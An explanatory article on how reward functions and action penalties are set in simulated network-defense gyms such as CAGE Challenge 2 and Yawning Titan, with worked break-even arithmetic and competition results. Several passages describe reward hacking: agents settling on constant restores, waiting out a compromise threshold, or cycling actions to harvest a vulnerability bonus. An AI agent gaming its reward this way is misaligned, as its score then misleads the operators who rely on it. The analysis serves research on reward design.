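# Reward Design and Operational Costs in Network Defense Gyms

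## What a network defense gym scores, and why the costs are hard to set

A network defense gym is a simulated computer network in which a software agent practices defending against an intruder. The simulator works out the consequences of the agent's actions and scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that later attempts score higher. This is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach used to train the programs that mastered Go and chess in the 2010s. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes in a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute in London that defense and intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have all released such gyms or published descriptions of them. Researchers train the agent in simulation so that the mistakes it learns from don't affect a working network.

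The score is the difficult part to design because it has to measure three kinds of harm in one unit: an intruder controlling a machine, employees losing access to a service, and the defender causing disruption by wiping or disconnecting machines. No market or rulebook sets their relative weights, so the gym's designer chooses them.

### How a defending agent learns

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which shows only part of what is happening in the network, and picks one action. It then gets a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the sizes for CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition that runs on an Australian simulator called CybORG. The observation has 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines, and the agent has 145 possible actions. An episode is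 a fixed number of steps, after which the simulator resets the network. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Bates and colleagues trained their agents on a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2 for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

The reward function is the rule that turns what happened in a step into the reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and researchers usually report its average as the agent's score. During training, most algorithms maximize a slightly different quantity, the discounted return:

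G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 for its agents, so a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Discounting matters in defense because a response lowers the reward now, while its benefit, keeping an intruder from spreading, comes later.

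Researchers name the agents in these gyms by color. The blue agent defends the network and is normally the only one that learns. The red agent attacks, following a fixed script in most gyms. Green agents simulate ordinary users who log in, send traffic and sometimes set off false alarms, but many gyms leave them out. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the advice of 25 specialists at a workshop, warns that without simulated users a blue agent may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic.

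### What the defender can do

Gyms usually give the defender a small set of high-level actions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the set used in CAGE Challenge 2. *Monitor* sweeps the whole network for signs of intrusion, and *analyze* examines one machine in depth. In a real network, neither would disrupt users much, though both take analysts' time and some computing capacity. In the gym, their main drawback is that each uses up the agent's one action for that step while the intruder keeps moving. A *decoy*, which is a fake service that slows an intruder down, also mostly doesn't affect users, but it takes work to maintain.

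The remaining actions interfere with the machines people use, and the choice among them depends on how far the attack has gone. The red agent in CAGE Challenge 2 first finds machines, then probes their services, exploits a weakness in one, gains full administrative control (root access), and finally disrupts the machine's function. *Remove* deletes the intruder's foothold and keeps the machine running, but it fails once the intruder has root access. *Restore*, or reimaging, returns the machine to a clean copy. It works even against an intruder with root access, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing. On a real network, the user would also lose any work that wasn't backed up.

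*Isolate*, which some gyms add, cuts a machine off from the network, stopping both the attacker's movement and legitimate use. In the scenario of *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), the defender works through a list of responses from lowest to highest cost. The last response blocks all outside access to the organization's gateway, which ends the intrusion but also cuts off service to every client.

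Human responders face the same choices, but in more stages. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, separates containment (stopping an incident from spreading), eradication (deleting malware, disabling stolen accounts) and recovery (rebuilding systems or restoring them from clean backups). Recovery includes checking the backup before use and the restored machine before it returns to service. NIST also tells responders to consider how much recovery would disrupt operations when they decide when to begin it. A restore in a gym combines all of this into one move, which in CAGE Challenge 2 takes the machine out of service for a single step.

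### The weighted sum

A reward function can charge for the attacker's presence, for lost availability, and for the defender's own response. The general form is

r = −(w1 × compromise + w2 × lost service + w3 × response)

where r is the reward for one step. *Compromise* measures the attacker's presence, for example as the number of machines the red agent controls; a gym may count a server for more than a workstation. *Lost service* is the shortfall in availability, meaning the services or machines that legitimate users cannot reach during the step, whether the attacker or the defender caused the outage. *Response* measures what the defender did, in the simplest case 1 if it restored a machine and 0 if it did not. The weights w1, w2 and w3 are zero or positive and convert each quantity into points. Because every term is a penalty, a perfect step scores zero.

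Some designers add small bonuses to the reward. To illustrate common practice, Hicks and colleagues give a reward that includes +0.1 for a step without intervention. In episodes of fixed length, this bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 on every intervention, because the two rewards differ by the same constant at every step and so rank policies the same way.

Leaving a term out of the reward is also a design decision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out checks for the rewards that train self-driving cars, and several apply directly here. One concerns outcomes that the reward function omits, which have no direct effect on the agent's score. With w2 at zero, an agent has no reason to avoid an outage unless the response fee happens to discourage it. NIST's guidance mentions another cost missing from the weighted sum above, which is that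 a quick return to normal operation can conflict with investigating the attacker. Another check is for double counting. If a designer penalizes a restore because it causes downtime, and also counts that downtime as lost service, the reward penalizes the agent twice for one outage.

Security specialists often divide security goals differently, into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mujtaba and colleagues use a weighted sum over these three, with a separate cost for each critical server under each goal. The goals still conflict, because an agent that leaves a compromised machine running spares its users downtime but raises the risk that data will leak.

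### Charging for a response

The simplest way to represent the cost of a response is a fixed action cost, a penalty the defender receives each time it uses the response, whatever the effect. CAGE Challenge 2 penalizes restores this way. The agent gets a clear and immediate signal, and the gym needs no simulated users. But the penalty is the same for an idle laptop at night as for a busy server at noon. Hicks and colleagues point out that a reward function can unintentionally treat restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server as equivalent.

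A gym can instead simulate the work that the network supports and let the cost follow from the downtime. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023), the defender maximizes a discounted sum, over all machines, of

η × workflow utility − intrusion cost

where workflow utility is the value of the service that clients receive and η (eta) sets how much a unit of that value counts against the cost of intrusion. The formula contains no separate fee for acting. A response that interrupts nobody costs nothing, and one that takes down a busy service costs whatever its clients lose. Someone still has to choose η, but it now puts a price on an outcome instead of an action. The approach is only as good as the simulation behind it. Hicks and colleagues point out that isolating or restoring a real machine may take seconds, minutes or longer, whereas standard reinforcement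 learning treats every step as the same length of time. If a gym gets the duration of a restore wrong, it gets the price wrong too.

The remaining option is to set a limit that the defender may not cross. For example, the defender might minimize compromise while keeping availability above 95 percent. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) does this with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a constraint to the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The designer sets the availability floor and doesn't have to choose a weight for lost service. The usual solution technique, Lagrangian relaxation, still introduces a weight, because it replaces the constraint with a penalty and searches for the penalty size at which the limit holds. A floor is probably easier for a manager to state than a weight. But unless the objective also counts lost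 service, the defender is not penalized for outages that leave availability above the floor.

### Implied exchange rates

Suppose a gym subtracts 0.2 points for each step a workstation is compromised, 1 point for each step a service is unreachable, and 3 points for each restore. One restore then counts as much as 15 steps of a compromised workstation or 3 steps of an unreachable service. These ratios are implied exchange rates, meaning how much of one loss the reward function treats as equal to one unit of another. Multiplying every penalty by ten would change neither the ratios nor the best policy, so the designer's judgment lies in choosing the ratios.

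At these rates, restoring an infected workstation with 10 steps left in an episode deducts 3 points and avoids at most 2 points of penalties. The highest-scoring agent therefore leaves the workstation infected, provided the intruder cannot spread from it. A restore breaks even with 15 steps left if rewards are not discounted, and with just over 16 left at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, even an infection that lasts forever deducts only 2 points in total, so a restore never raises the score.

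The same penalties also determine how much evidence the agent needs before it wipes a machine. With 50 steps left and no discounting, leaving an infection alone loses 10 points and restoring the machine loses 3, so restoring is worthwhile when the chance of infection exceeds 30 percent. If the agent acted right at that threshold, about seven in ten of the machines it wiped would be clean. These penalties therefore imply a tolerance for false alarms that few designers would write down as a policy.

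In the closest published version of this exercise, Knox and colleagues calculated "indifference points" for reward functions from research on self-driving cars. An indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. The calculation was possible for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway above one that never starts. At the crash rate the researchers estimated for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, all nine scored driving at least as high as staying parked. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their numbers had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained agent behaved satisfactorily. A car trained this way can drive tolerably in the test at hand even if no one has looked at the ratios between those numbers.

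### No winning state

In chess the rules define success, so a designer can award +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else. If someone adds points for captured pieces and the program starts chasing pieces at the expense of the game, its losses show the error. Bates and colleagues observe that network defense has no equivalent, because the defender never definitively wins. The attacker can always come back, and the users continue to need their machines.

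The weights therefore shape both the agent's training and its evaluation, since researchers mostly report average return. Scores from two different reward functions aren't directly comparable, and a high score shows only that the agent did well under the weights it trained on. Hicks and colleagues recommend directly examining which machines the attacker reached, where the defender acted, and how often it used each action.

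Most gyms use dense rewards, which assign values to many states and actions at every step. These give the learner constant guidance, but the number of implied trade-offs grows quickly (ten separate values imply 45 pairwise trade-offs), and Bates and colleagues describe the resulting equivalences as potentially arbitrary. Sparse rewards apply to only one or two defined outcomes, such as +1 for every step in which the attacker holds no machine. They require fewer judgments, but the agent may rarely meet the rewarded outcome and so learn slowly. They still involve some judgment, since leaving out a response term sets the explicit penalty for restoring a machine to zero.

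Badly chosen penalties can favor a degenerate policy, one that scores acceptably by repeating a behavior no real operator would accept. CSET gives an extreme example, in which an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems can succeed by turning them all off. The invented penalties above allow a milder version of this. If the intruder can take 20 workstations, doing nothing eventually loses 4 points a step, while restoring a machine at every step loses 3. An agent that can hold off the intruder this way, and has found nothing better, will settle on restoring machines continuously. Researchers often call such behavior reward hacking. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair to the agent because it has correctly optimized a flawed objective.

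### The main gyms

Yawning Titan, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supported, reduces a network to an abstract graph and lets researchers freely change the layout, actions and rewards. PrimAITE, from the same British program, models a network in more detail, including the information exchanges it must carry. Cyberwheel, the testbed used in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), builds networks of routers, subnets and hosts from a configuration file and lets researchers customize the rewards. CAGE Challenge 2, the version of CybORG that appears most often in the literature, has one agent defend a small network that supports a factory. In CAGE Challenge 4, several agents defend a larger organization's network.

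## CAGE Challenge 2: one point for every restored machine

CAGE Challenge 2 ran from April to July 2022, organized by members of TTCP, a defense research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They hoped to attract researchers from outside security, so they built the security details into the simulator and asked entrants only for a defending agent (TTCP CAGE working group, *Call for Submissions*, 2022). Researchers kept using the challenge after it closed. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) call it the most popular benchmark in the field and count more than 30 methods tested on it. All of those methods lost one point for disruption each time they restored a machine.

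### The network and the foothold

The network has 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The outermost subnet contains five user workstations. The middle one contains three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The innermost contains three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running and is the attacker's target.

Entrants had to handle three scripted red agents without being told which one they faced. *B-line* is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. According to a guide in the Alan Turing Institute's public code repository *cyborg_plus_plus*, it moves from a workstation to one of two enterprise servers, then to the third enterprise server, and then directly to the operational server. *Meander* starts with no information about the network and tries to take every machine in one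 subnet before moving to the next. *Sleep* does nothing, which tests whether a defender overreacts to the false alarms that the simulated users generate.

The red agent begins every episode in control of one workstation, User 0, and the defender cannot evict it. According to Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, the organizers added this foothold "to prevent trivial defence strategies". Without it, a defender could restore the attacker's only machine in the first step and do nothing for the rest of the episode, losing only one point in total. A real response team would look for the entry point and close it, but the defender in the gym can only keep pushing the attacker back, and may have to repeat any restore because the attack can always start again from User 0.

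### The formula

Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I

H is the number of ordinary machines (workstations and operational hosts) on which the attacker has root access, and S is the number of servers (enterprise and operational) on which it does. R is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H cancels the penalty for User 0, which the defender cannot avoid. The defender loses 14.7 points in a step when the attacker has root access on every machine counted in H and S and disrupts the operational server.

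The published descriptions differ on the last term. Kiely and colleagues' formula applies the 10-point penalty at each step in which the attacker carries out a disruption. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, the penalty continues at every step until the defender restores the operational server, whether or not the attacker acts again. The scores match if the attacker repeats the disruption at every step and differ if it stops.

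Several things cost nothing. An attacker with ordinary user-level access to a machine does not affect the score until it gains root access. Decoys, analysis, monitoring and removal are all free apart from the step they use up. (The competition had no isolate action, though researchers have since added one.)

Restoring a machine subtracts one point from the defender's score, however many people depend on that machine. Hammar and colleagues describe a restore as temporarily disrupting the machine's service, but the gym simulates no downtime or lost work that could lower the score further.

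### What one restore is worth

A restore subtracts one point and a compromised workstation subtracts 0.1 points per step, so restoring a workstation breaks even only if it would otherwise have stayed compromised for at least ten steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Bates and colleagues used, the threshold rises to about 10.5 steps, or eleven in practice. A compromised server subtracts one point per step, so restoring it breaks even after a single step. One disruption of the operational server subtracts as many points as ten restores, or as a workstation that stays compromised for 100 steps.

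These figures also determine how sure the agent must be that a machine is compromised before wiping it. With ten steps left and no discounting, leaving a compromised server alone would lose the agent 10 points, so wiping it is worthwhile if the chance of compromise is above 10 percent. With ten steps left, a workstation is not worth wiping even if the agent is certain it is compromised, unless the attacker could use it to reach something more valuable.

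The simulator scores each step after both agents have acted, so a successful restore avoids the penalty for the current step as well as for later ones. In the last nine steps of an episode, however, too few penalties remain, and restoring a workstation loses more points than it saves. Those nine steps make up 9 percent of a 100-step episode and 30 percent of a 30-step one, and the competition used both lengths. Restoring a server still breaks even on the last step. Real networks have no last step, so this part of the incentive comes entirely from the competition's division of time into episodes. The agent's 52-bit observation also contains no clock, so an agent can act on the deadline only if it counts the steps itself.

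This assumes that a restored machine stays clean, which the attacker's permanent foothold makes doubtful. An attacker that already knows a machine's services needs only two steps to retake it, one to exploit a weakness and one to gain root access. A restore then saves two steps of penalties, which is 0.2 points on a workstation and 2 points on a server. Since each restore deducts one point, repeated restores are worthwhile on a server but not on a workstation, judged by the compromise penalties alone.

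The larger benefit of a restore is that it delays the attacker. If the attacker will eventually reach the operational server, delaying it by one step anywhere on the route avoids one step of the heaviest losses, about 13 points for B-line. A workstation restore that does this is worth far more than its one-point penalty. An agent has to learn this from experience, however, because the reward for that step includes only the penalty and a gain of 0.1.

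### How the defenders scored

The organizers ran every defender against all three attackers, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and added up the nine average returns. They also published four baselines, which *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces. One does nothing, one picks actions at random, and one follows a simple rule whose only response is to restore machines. The fourth learned its policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

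| Defender | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Total, nine trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134.0 | −972.4 | −3,112.2 |
| Random actions | −726.9 | −566.4 | −2,015.6 |
| Restore rule | −184.3 | −192.6 | −823.9 |
| PPO baseline | −30.2 | −22.2 | −95.5 |
| Second place (Apple) | −11.5 | −19.5 | −57.1 |
| First place (CardiffUni) | −13.8 | −16.6 | −54.6 |

Against the B-line attacker, a defender that did nothing lost 654 more points in 100-step episodes than in 50-step ones, or 13.1 per extra step. This matches the formula's penalty for an attacker that holds one workstation (0.1), two enterprise servers and the operational server (1 each), and disrupts the operational server at every step (10). The totals also imply that an unopposed B-line attacker starts disrupting that server after roughly 15 steps.

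The penalty for restoring looks small next to losses on that scale. A defender that restores a machine at every step loses at most 100 points to restores in a 100-step episode, so it scores far better than an idle one if it keeps the attacker away from the operational server even part of the time. The restore rule lost about a sixth as much as the idle defender against B-line over 100 steps. But in 30-step episodes against Meander, it lost 44.3 points, more than doing nothing (39.3) or acting at random (33.4). Meander spends its early steps among the workstations, where each compromise subtracts 0.1 points, so a defender that loses a full point to undo one falls behind.

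The restore rule did worst, relative to the alternatives, when there was no attack. Wolk and colleagues leave the Sleep attacker out of their table to save space, but subtracting the six listed scores from the total gives its share. The restore rule lost 165.5 points against this attacker, which does nothing. Only restores can lose points then, so the rule wiped a machine at about 92 percent of the 180 steps. For the random defender, the same subtraction leaves a loss of 16.2 points, almost exactly the expected loss from choosing uniformly among 145 actions, 13 of which are restores. The restore rule's competition total was still almost four times better than that of doing nothing.

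The entrants did much better. Kiely and colleagues list 17 submissions, with average scores over 100 steps ranging from about −11 to −54 against B-line and from −17 to −68 against Meander. No agent had the best score against both attackers. CardiffUni's winning entry identified the attacker, then handed control to a policy trained against it. Apple's second-place entry took a vote among several groups of trained policies.

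These scores limit how often the leading agents could have restored machines. Each restore loses a point, so an agent that lost 13.8 points in an average 100-step episode cannot have averaged more than about 14 restores, even if it lost points for nothing else. The leaders relied instead on actions that carry no penalty, in very different proportions. CardiffUni's agent mostly analyzed machines and removed intruders before they could gain root access. The agents in second and third place mostly set decoys. Decoys strongly favor the defender under this scoring because placing one takes a single step, loses no points, and usually uses up at least two of the attacker's steps.

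The CardiffUni agent's mix of actions also changed with episode length, with relatively more decoys in short episodes and more removal in long ones. Kiely and colleagues suggest that the best strategy may change toward the end of an episode. A simpler explanation is that the agent sets up its decoys early, and those steps make up a larger share of a short episode. Apple's agent adapted to the attacker, concentrating on one type of decoy against B-line and using a wider range of decoys and more restores against Meander.

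Removal carries no penalty, so an agent loses no points by trying it when it has no better action. An operator would probably object to software that kept killing processes on machines without an intruder, but this behavior would not affect the score.

The simulator's rules give an agent some reason to accept the one-point penalty for a restore even when the attacker has only user-level access and *remove*, which has no penalty, could evict it. According to the Turing guide, if the attacker tries to gain root access in the same step as the defender acts, the attempt beats a removal but loses to a restore, and removal fails against certain exploits whatever the timing. Losing a point to be certain of evicting the attacker may therefore be reasonable, especially on a server. It is hard to say whether a real operator would agree, since a restore in the gym does not disrupt users.

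Almost all the submissions scored exactly zero against Sleep, which Kiely and colleagues take to mean that the agents recognized the absence of a threat. A zero shows that they did not restore machines in response to false alarms, which is where the restore rule failed, but they may still have acted on the network in other ways. An agent could set decoys and remove processes at every step against Sleep and still score zero, and so could an agent that had learned never to restore anything.

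The top entries probably had little left to gain. Wolk and colleagues trained a policy that knew which attacker it faced and received perfect information about the network, and its total of −54.7 was almost the same as CardiffUni's. Kiely and colleagues note that an exploit has a small chance of giving the attacker root access before any defender can respond, so a defender cannot achieve a perfect zero against an active attacker.

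### A fault in the scoring

The simulator did not always apply the formula correctly. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, report that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. When the penalty failed to appear, an agent lost no points for leaving the machine compromised but still lost one for restoring it. An agent trained in that simulator could therefore learn to ignore some intrusions for reasons unrelated to security.

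They found other faults that could distort agents' behavior. The simulator mixed up two of the decoys and didn't show the defender some intrusions. It also reported every removal as a success, even when it failed, which may have encouraged agents to rely on removal. The team released a corrected version of the simulator along with MiniCAGE, a much faster reimplementation that Bates and colleagues later used in their experiments.

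It is unclear how much the faulty penalty affected the competition. To check MiniCAGE, Emerson and colleagues ran three simple defenders against B-line and Meander in both MiniCAGE and the original gym, for 500 episodes per pairing. The average scores agreed within the standard error, which suggests that the faults had little effect on simple defenders' totals. This is weaker evidence about the leading entries, because their scores lie only a few points apart and their policies depended on finer details of the simulator. The competition's rankings came from the uncorrected version, so a small difference between an old score and a new one may not mean much.

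### Four alleged biases

Bates and colleagues argue that the weights bias agents toward poor policies even when the simulator applies them correctly. They give four reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

Every compromised workstation carries the same penalty, even though some are easier to break into than others, and the same is true of the enterprise servers. On B-line's route, two of the enterprise servers are alternatives to each other and the third is the gateway to the operational server, yet each carries a penalty of one point a step. Although one complaint is that the penalties ignore these differences, a reward function does not need to include them. The learning algorithm estimates the losses that follow from each situation, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a 10-point disruption five steps away still counts as 9.5 points. A well-trained agent will protect the gateway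 server for that reason alone, and a higher penalty for losing it would count the same danger twice. Uniform penalties can still slow learning, since the agent has to discover by experience which machines matter.

Bates and colleagues also object that the operational server carries the same one-point penalty as an enterprise server, although an attacker with root access there is one action away from the worst outcome in the game. When they trained agents in MiniCAGE with the standard weights, the attacker gained root access on the operational server about eight times per 100-step episode but disrupted it only 0.03 times, or once in about 33 episodes. Despite the equal penalty, the agents had evidently learned to prevent disruption of this server, but they had not learned to keep the attacker off it. Few operators would be comfortable with a defense that so often stops the attacker only at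 the last moment.

The operational hosts sit in the same subnet as the operational server, but the defender loses only 0.1 points for each step that one is compromised, the same as for an ordinary workstation. Bates and colleagues warn that agents trained on these weights would do badly against an attacker that used the hosts as a route to the server. Their experiments cannot confirm this because they used only the B-line attacker, which never touches the operational hosts. The general concern is reasonable, since Wolk and colleagues found that all their agents did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than those the agents had trained against. Agents trained only against fixed attackers would probably have this weakness under any weights.

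The most serious criticism concerns the restore penalty, which equals the penalty for one step of a compromised server or ten steps of a compromised workstation. Bates and colleagues argue that this pushes agents toward restoring only servers, when stopping the attacker among the workstations would be safer. The break-even arithmetic is consistent with this, as is the behavior of the agents they trained with the standard weights. Those agents restored a machine in most steps. About 81 percent of their restores were in the enterprise and operational subnets and the rest were on workstations, so the agents clearly favored servers but did not restore them exclusively.

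The competition results suggest that the weights don't make this the best policy. Bates and colleagues consider the possibility that they do, and that the best way to protect the operational server under this reward is to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker there. Their agents lost an average of 0.99 points a step against the B-line attacker, or about 99 points in 100 steps, mostly from penalties for restoring machines. Against the same attacker, the organizers' PPO baseline lost 30 points and CardiffUni's agent lost 14. These scores come from simulators that are not identical, but the gap is much larger than any Emerson and colleagues saw when they compared the two simulators.

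More likely, constant restoring is a local optimum in training. Once an agent has let the attacker reach the enterprise servers, it gains about two points for each point it loses by restoring them, so each restore looks worthwhile and the operational server stays safe. A better policy would stop the attacker earlier with decoys and removals, which carry no penalty, but the agent may not find it through small changes to its current behavior. A larger restore penalty would make constant restoring less attractive, but it would also apply to the restores that a good defender needs.

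## Yawning Titan and PrimAITE: a price list for actions, and a score for working services

CAGE Challenge 2 directly penalized only one action, restoring a machine. Yawning Titan assigns a reward value to almost every action the defender can take, including doing nothing. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) released the gym in July 2022, and its code guide, *YAWNING-TITAN* (2022), lists "simplicity over complexity" as the first design aim. Each node in the gym's graph represents one machine, and *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on another simulator, notes that all the nodes are of a single type. A node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1 and may be compromised or isolated, but it has no files, users or services.

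Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, left this detail out of Yawning Titan on purpose so that researchers could set up a network and test an algorithm quickly. But a gym without services cannot record an outage, so the penalty for an action has to stand in for any disruption the action would cause.

### The prices

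Bates and colleagues tabulate the action penalties from the gym's public code. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023), which reports on agents trained in the gym, gives the same figures for six of the eight actions, along with some extra conditions.

| Action | Points | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | Penalty if many nodes are infected |
| Scan the network | 0 | |
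| Reconnect a node | 0 | +5 if fewer nodes are then isolated |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 | |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 | Penalty if the node was already safe or too many are infected |
| Restore a node | −1 | Same as for making a node safe |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | 5 more points lost above the permitted number |
| Isolate a node | −10 | |

Two more reward terms depend on the state of the network. When more than 30 percent of the nodes are compromised, the defender loses one point per compromised node at every step. When a node's vulnerability falls, the defender gains four times the reduction. Acuto and colleagues also describe rewards for removing the attacker, and 100 points gained or lost at the end of the game. Both end-of-game rewards default to zero in the gym's settings (Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*), so the 100 points depend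 on the configuration. The settings include three alternative reward functions, and users can also write their own.

One isolation therefore loses the defender as many points as ten restores, and adding one deceptive node loses as many as eight restores. A deceptive node is a fake machine inserted between two real ones to slow the attacker. In CAGE Challenge 2, decoys lost the defender no points. Scanning for unnoticed intrusions in Yawning Titan has no penalty, but the defender gives up the half point it would have earned for doing nothing.

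Andrew and colleagues penalize actions because the defender could otherwise adopt a trivial solution such as disconnecting every node, although they add that in a hostile environment this is sometimes the best option. They also point out that shutting down a node can be very expensive because of the services running on it. That is a reason to penalize isolation, and perhaps to penalize it more than a restore, but it doesn't explain why the penalty is 10 and not 5 or 50. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and find no clear justification for their sizes or for the equivalences they create.

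The designers' own experiment used a different formula. It added up an equal cost for every compromised node, raised the sum to the power of 1.5, and added the cost of the defender's action. They included the exponent because it had helped a reinforcement learning agent converge in a similar environment. But it also implies that each additional compromise does more harm than the one before, since the tenth compromised node adds about 4.6 times as much to the total as the first.

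### Three free compromises in a network of ten

The following example is a deduction from the published reward values, not a record of how trained agents behaved. In a network of ten nodes, suppose the attacker holds three. That is exactly 30 percent, which does not exceed the threshold, so the defender receives no penalty for them. Doing nothing gains 0.5 points a step. Restoring a node loses 1 point, which leaves the defender 1.5 points worse off than doing nothing, and making a node safe leaves it 1 point worse off. If the attacker stays where it is, the defender does not recover that loss, however long the episode lasts.

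Once a fourth node is compromised, all four count toward the penalty, so doing nothing yields 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 points a step. The attacker moves first in each step, and the gym calculates the reward after the defender acts, so restoring one node immediately avoids the whole penalty and yields −1. This reward scheme favors a defender that waits for the fourth node to fall, restores one, and goes back to waiting.

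Waiting doesn't gain the defender much, though. Suppose the attacker captures a new node in a quarter of all steps, regardless of how many it holds. Over 100 steps it makes 25 captures. A defender that restores every captured node at once scores 100 × 0.5 − 25 × 1.5 = 12.5 points. A defender that leaves the first three alone needs 22 restores and scores 17. It gains 4.5 points by leaving three machines captured for most of the episode, nearly 280 machine-steps in total, without any penalty. On a real network the intruder could spend that time copying data. The advantage would vanish if the three footholds opened enough new routes for three extra captures, so what an agent learned would probably depend on the layout of the network.

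The extra terms that Acuto and colleagues describe could also change the result. Restoring one of the three nodes would bring an immediate net gain if the reward for removing the attacker exceeded 1.5 points, and making it safe would do so if the reward exceeded 1 point. The penalty for doing nothing encourages the defender to act only when many nodes are infected, and at that stage another penalty discourages it from restoring them.

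Bates and colleagues simplified the list before training agents on it, so their experiments don't test the threshold. In their version, the defender loses 1 point for every compromised node, even if there is only one. It also loses 0.5 points for restoring a node and 0.1 for doing nothing. A single compromised node is therefore worth restoring in the step it appears, because restoring it scores −0.5 points and doing nothing scores −1.1.

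The threshold is a percentage of nodes, while the penalty for each action is fixed, so the relative weight of compromises and actions changes with the size of the network. With 100 nodes, the first 30 compromises bring no penalty, and the next one brings a penalty of 31 points a step. Restoring a node still loses only one point. In a network of two nodes, even the first compromise is penalized, because one node is half the network.

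### A one-time charge for isolation

Isolating a node lowers the defender's score by 10.5 points compared with doing nothing, the same penalty as seven restores. In the ten-node example, isolation is worthwhile only if it lets the defender avoid more than seven restores later.

The defender pays this price once, when it cuts the connection. A node that stays offline for 200 steps loses it no more points than one that stays offline for two. The 5 points for reconnecting give the defender a reason to bring the node back eventually, but without discounting it gains the same 5 points however long the outage lasted. (It can't profit by repeatedly cutting and reconnecting a node, because each round trip loses 5 points overall.)

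The penalty for an action is also the same for every node. *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence* (Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a reward designed to avoid disrupting high-value nodes, and reports a 17 to 18 percent improvement in the number of isolated nodes.

### When hardening a node pays

An agent that reduces a node's vulnerability loses 0.5 points and gains four times the reduction, so it makes a net gain when the reduction exceeds 0.125. Doing nothing gains 0.5 points, so hardening a node earns a higher immediate reward only when the reduction exceeds 0.25. Lowering a node's vulnerability from 1 to 0 in a single action yields 3.5 points. Doing it in five actions of 0.2 protects the node equally well but yields 0.3 points per action, less than doing nothing.

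The bonus also rewards a benefit that the defender would receive anyway, because a less vulnerable node is harder to capture. Andrew and colleagues give the percentage chance that an attack succeeds as

100 × s² / (s + 1 − v)

where s is the attacker's skill and v is the node's vulnerability, both between 0 and 1. With the skill of 0.25 that they used, the chance is 25 percent at v = 1, about 8 percent at v = 0.5 and 5 percent at v = 0. The first half of the reduction prevents far more captures than the second, yet each half earns the same 2-point bonus.

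Some configurations might let an agent collect the bonus repeatedly. Dstl's *yawning_titan.game_modes.components.blue_agent*, the gym's documentation of the defender's actions, includes settings under which making a node safe raises its vulnerability or sets it to a random value. The tabulated action scores include a reward for lowering vulnerability but no matching penalty for raising it. An agent could make a node safe, raising its vulnerability by d, then lower it by d in the next step. The two actions together earn 4d − 1 points, while doing nothing twice earns 1, so the cycle scores higher when d is above 0.5. The penalty for making an already safe node safe would reduce the cycle's score, perhaps enough to remove this advantage.

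Bates and colleagues cite a standard result on avoiding such loopholes. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they equal the change in some fixed measure of how good the network's state is. For vulnerability, the gym would have to penalize every increase at the same rate as it rewards a decrease, apart from a small adjustment for discounting.

### Winning with a low score

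Acuto and colleagues' results show that a defender can win many games and still score poorly. They trained agents on networks of 18, 50 and 100 nodes. The attacker won by taking over 80 percent of the network, and the defender won by lasting 500 steps. On the larger networks, games lasted longer, and the defender won many of them by slowing the attacker with heavily penalized actions such as adding deceptive nodes. Those actions and the longer games lowered the score. Agents trained with PPO averaged around −2,000 points on the 100-node network, so the 100 points for a win made little difference to the total.

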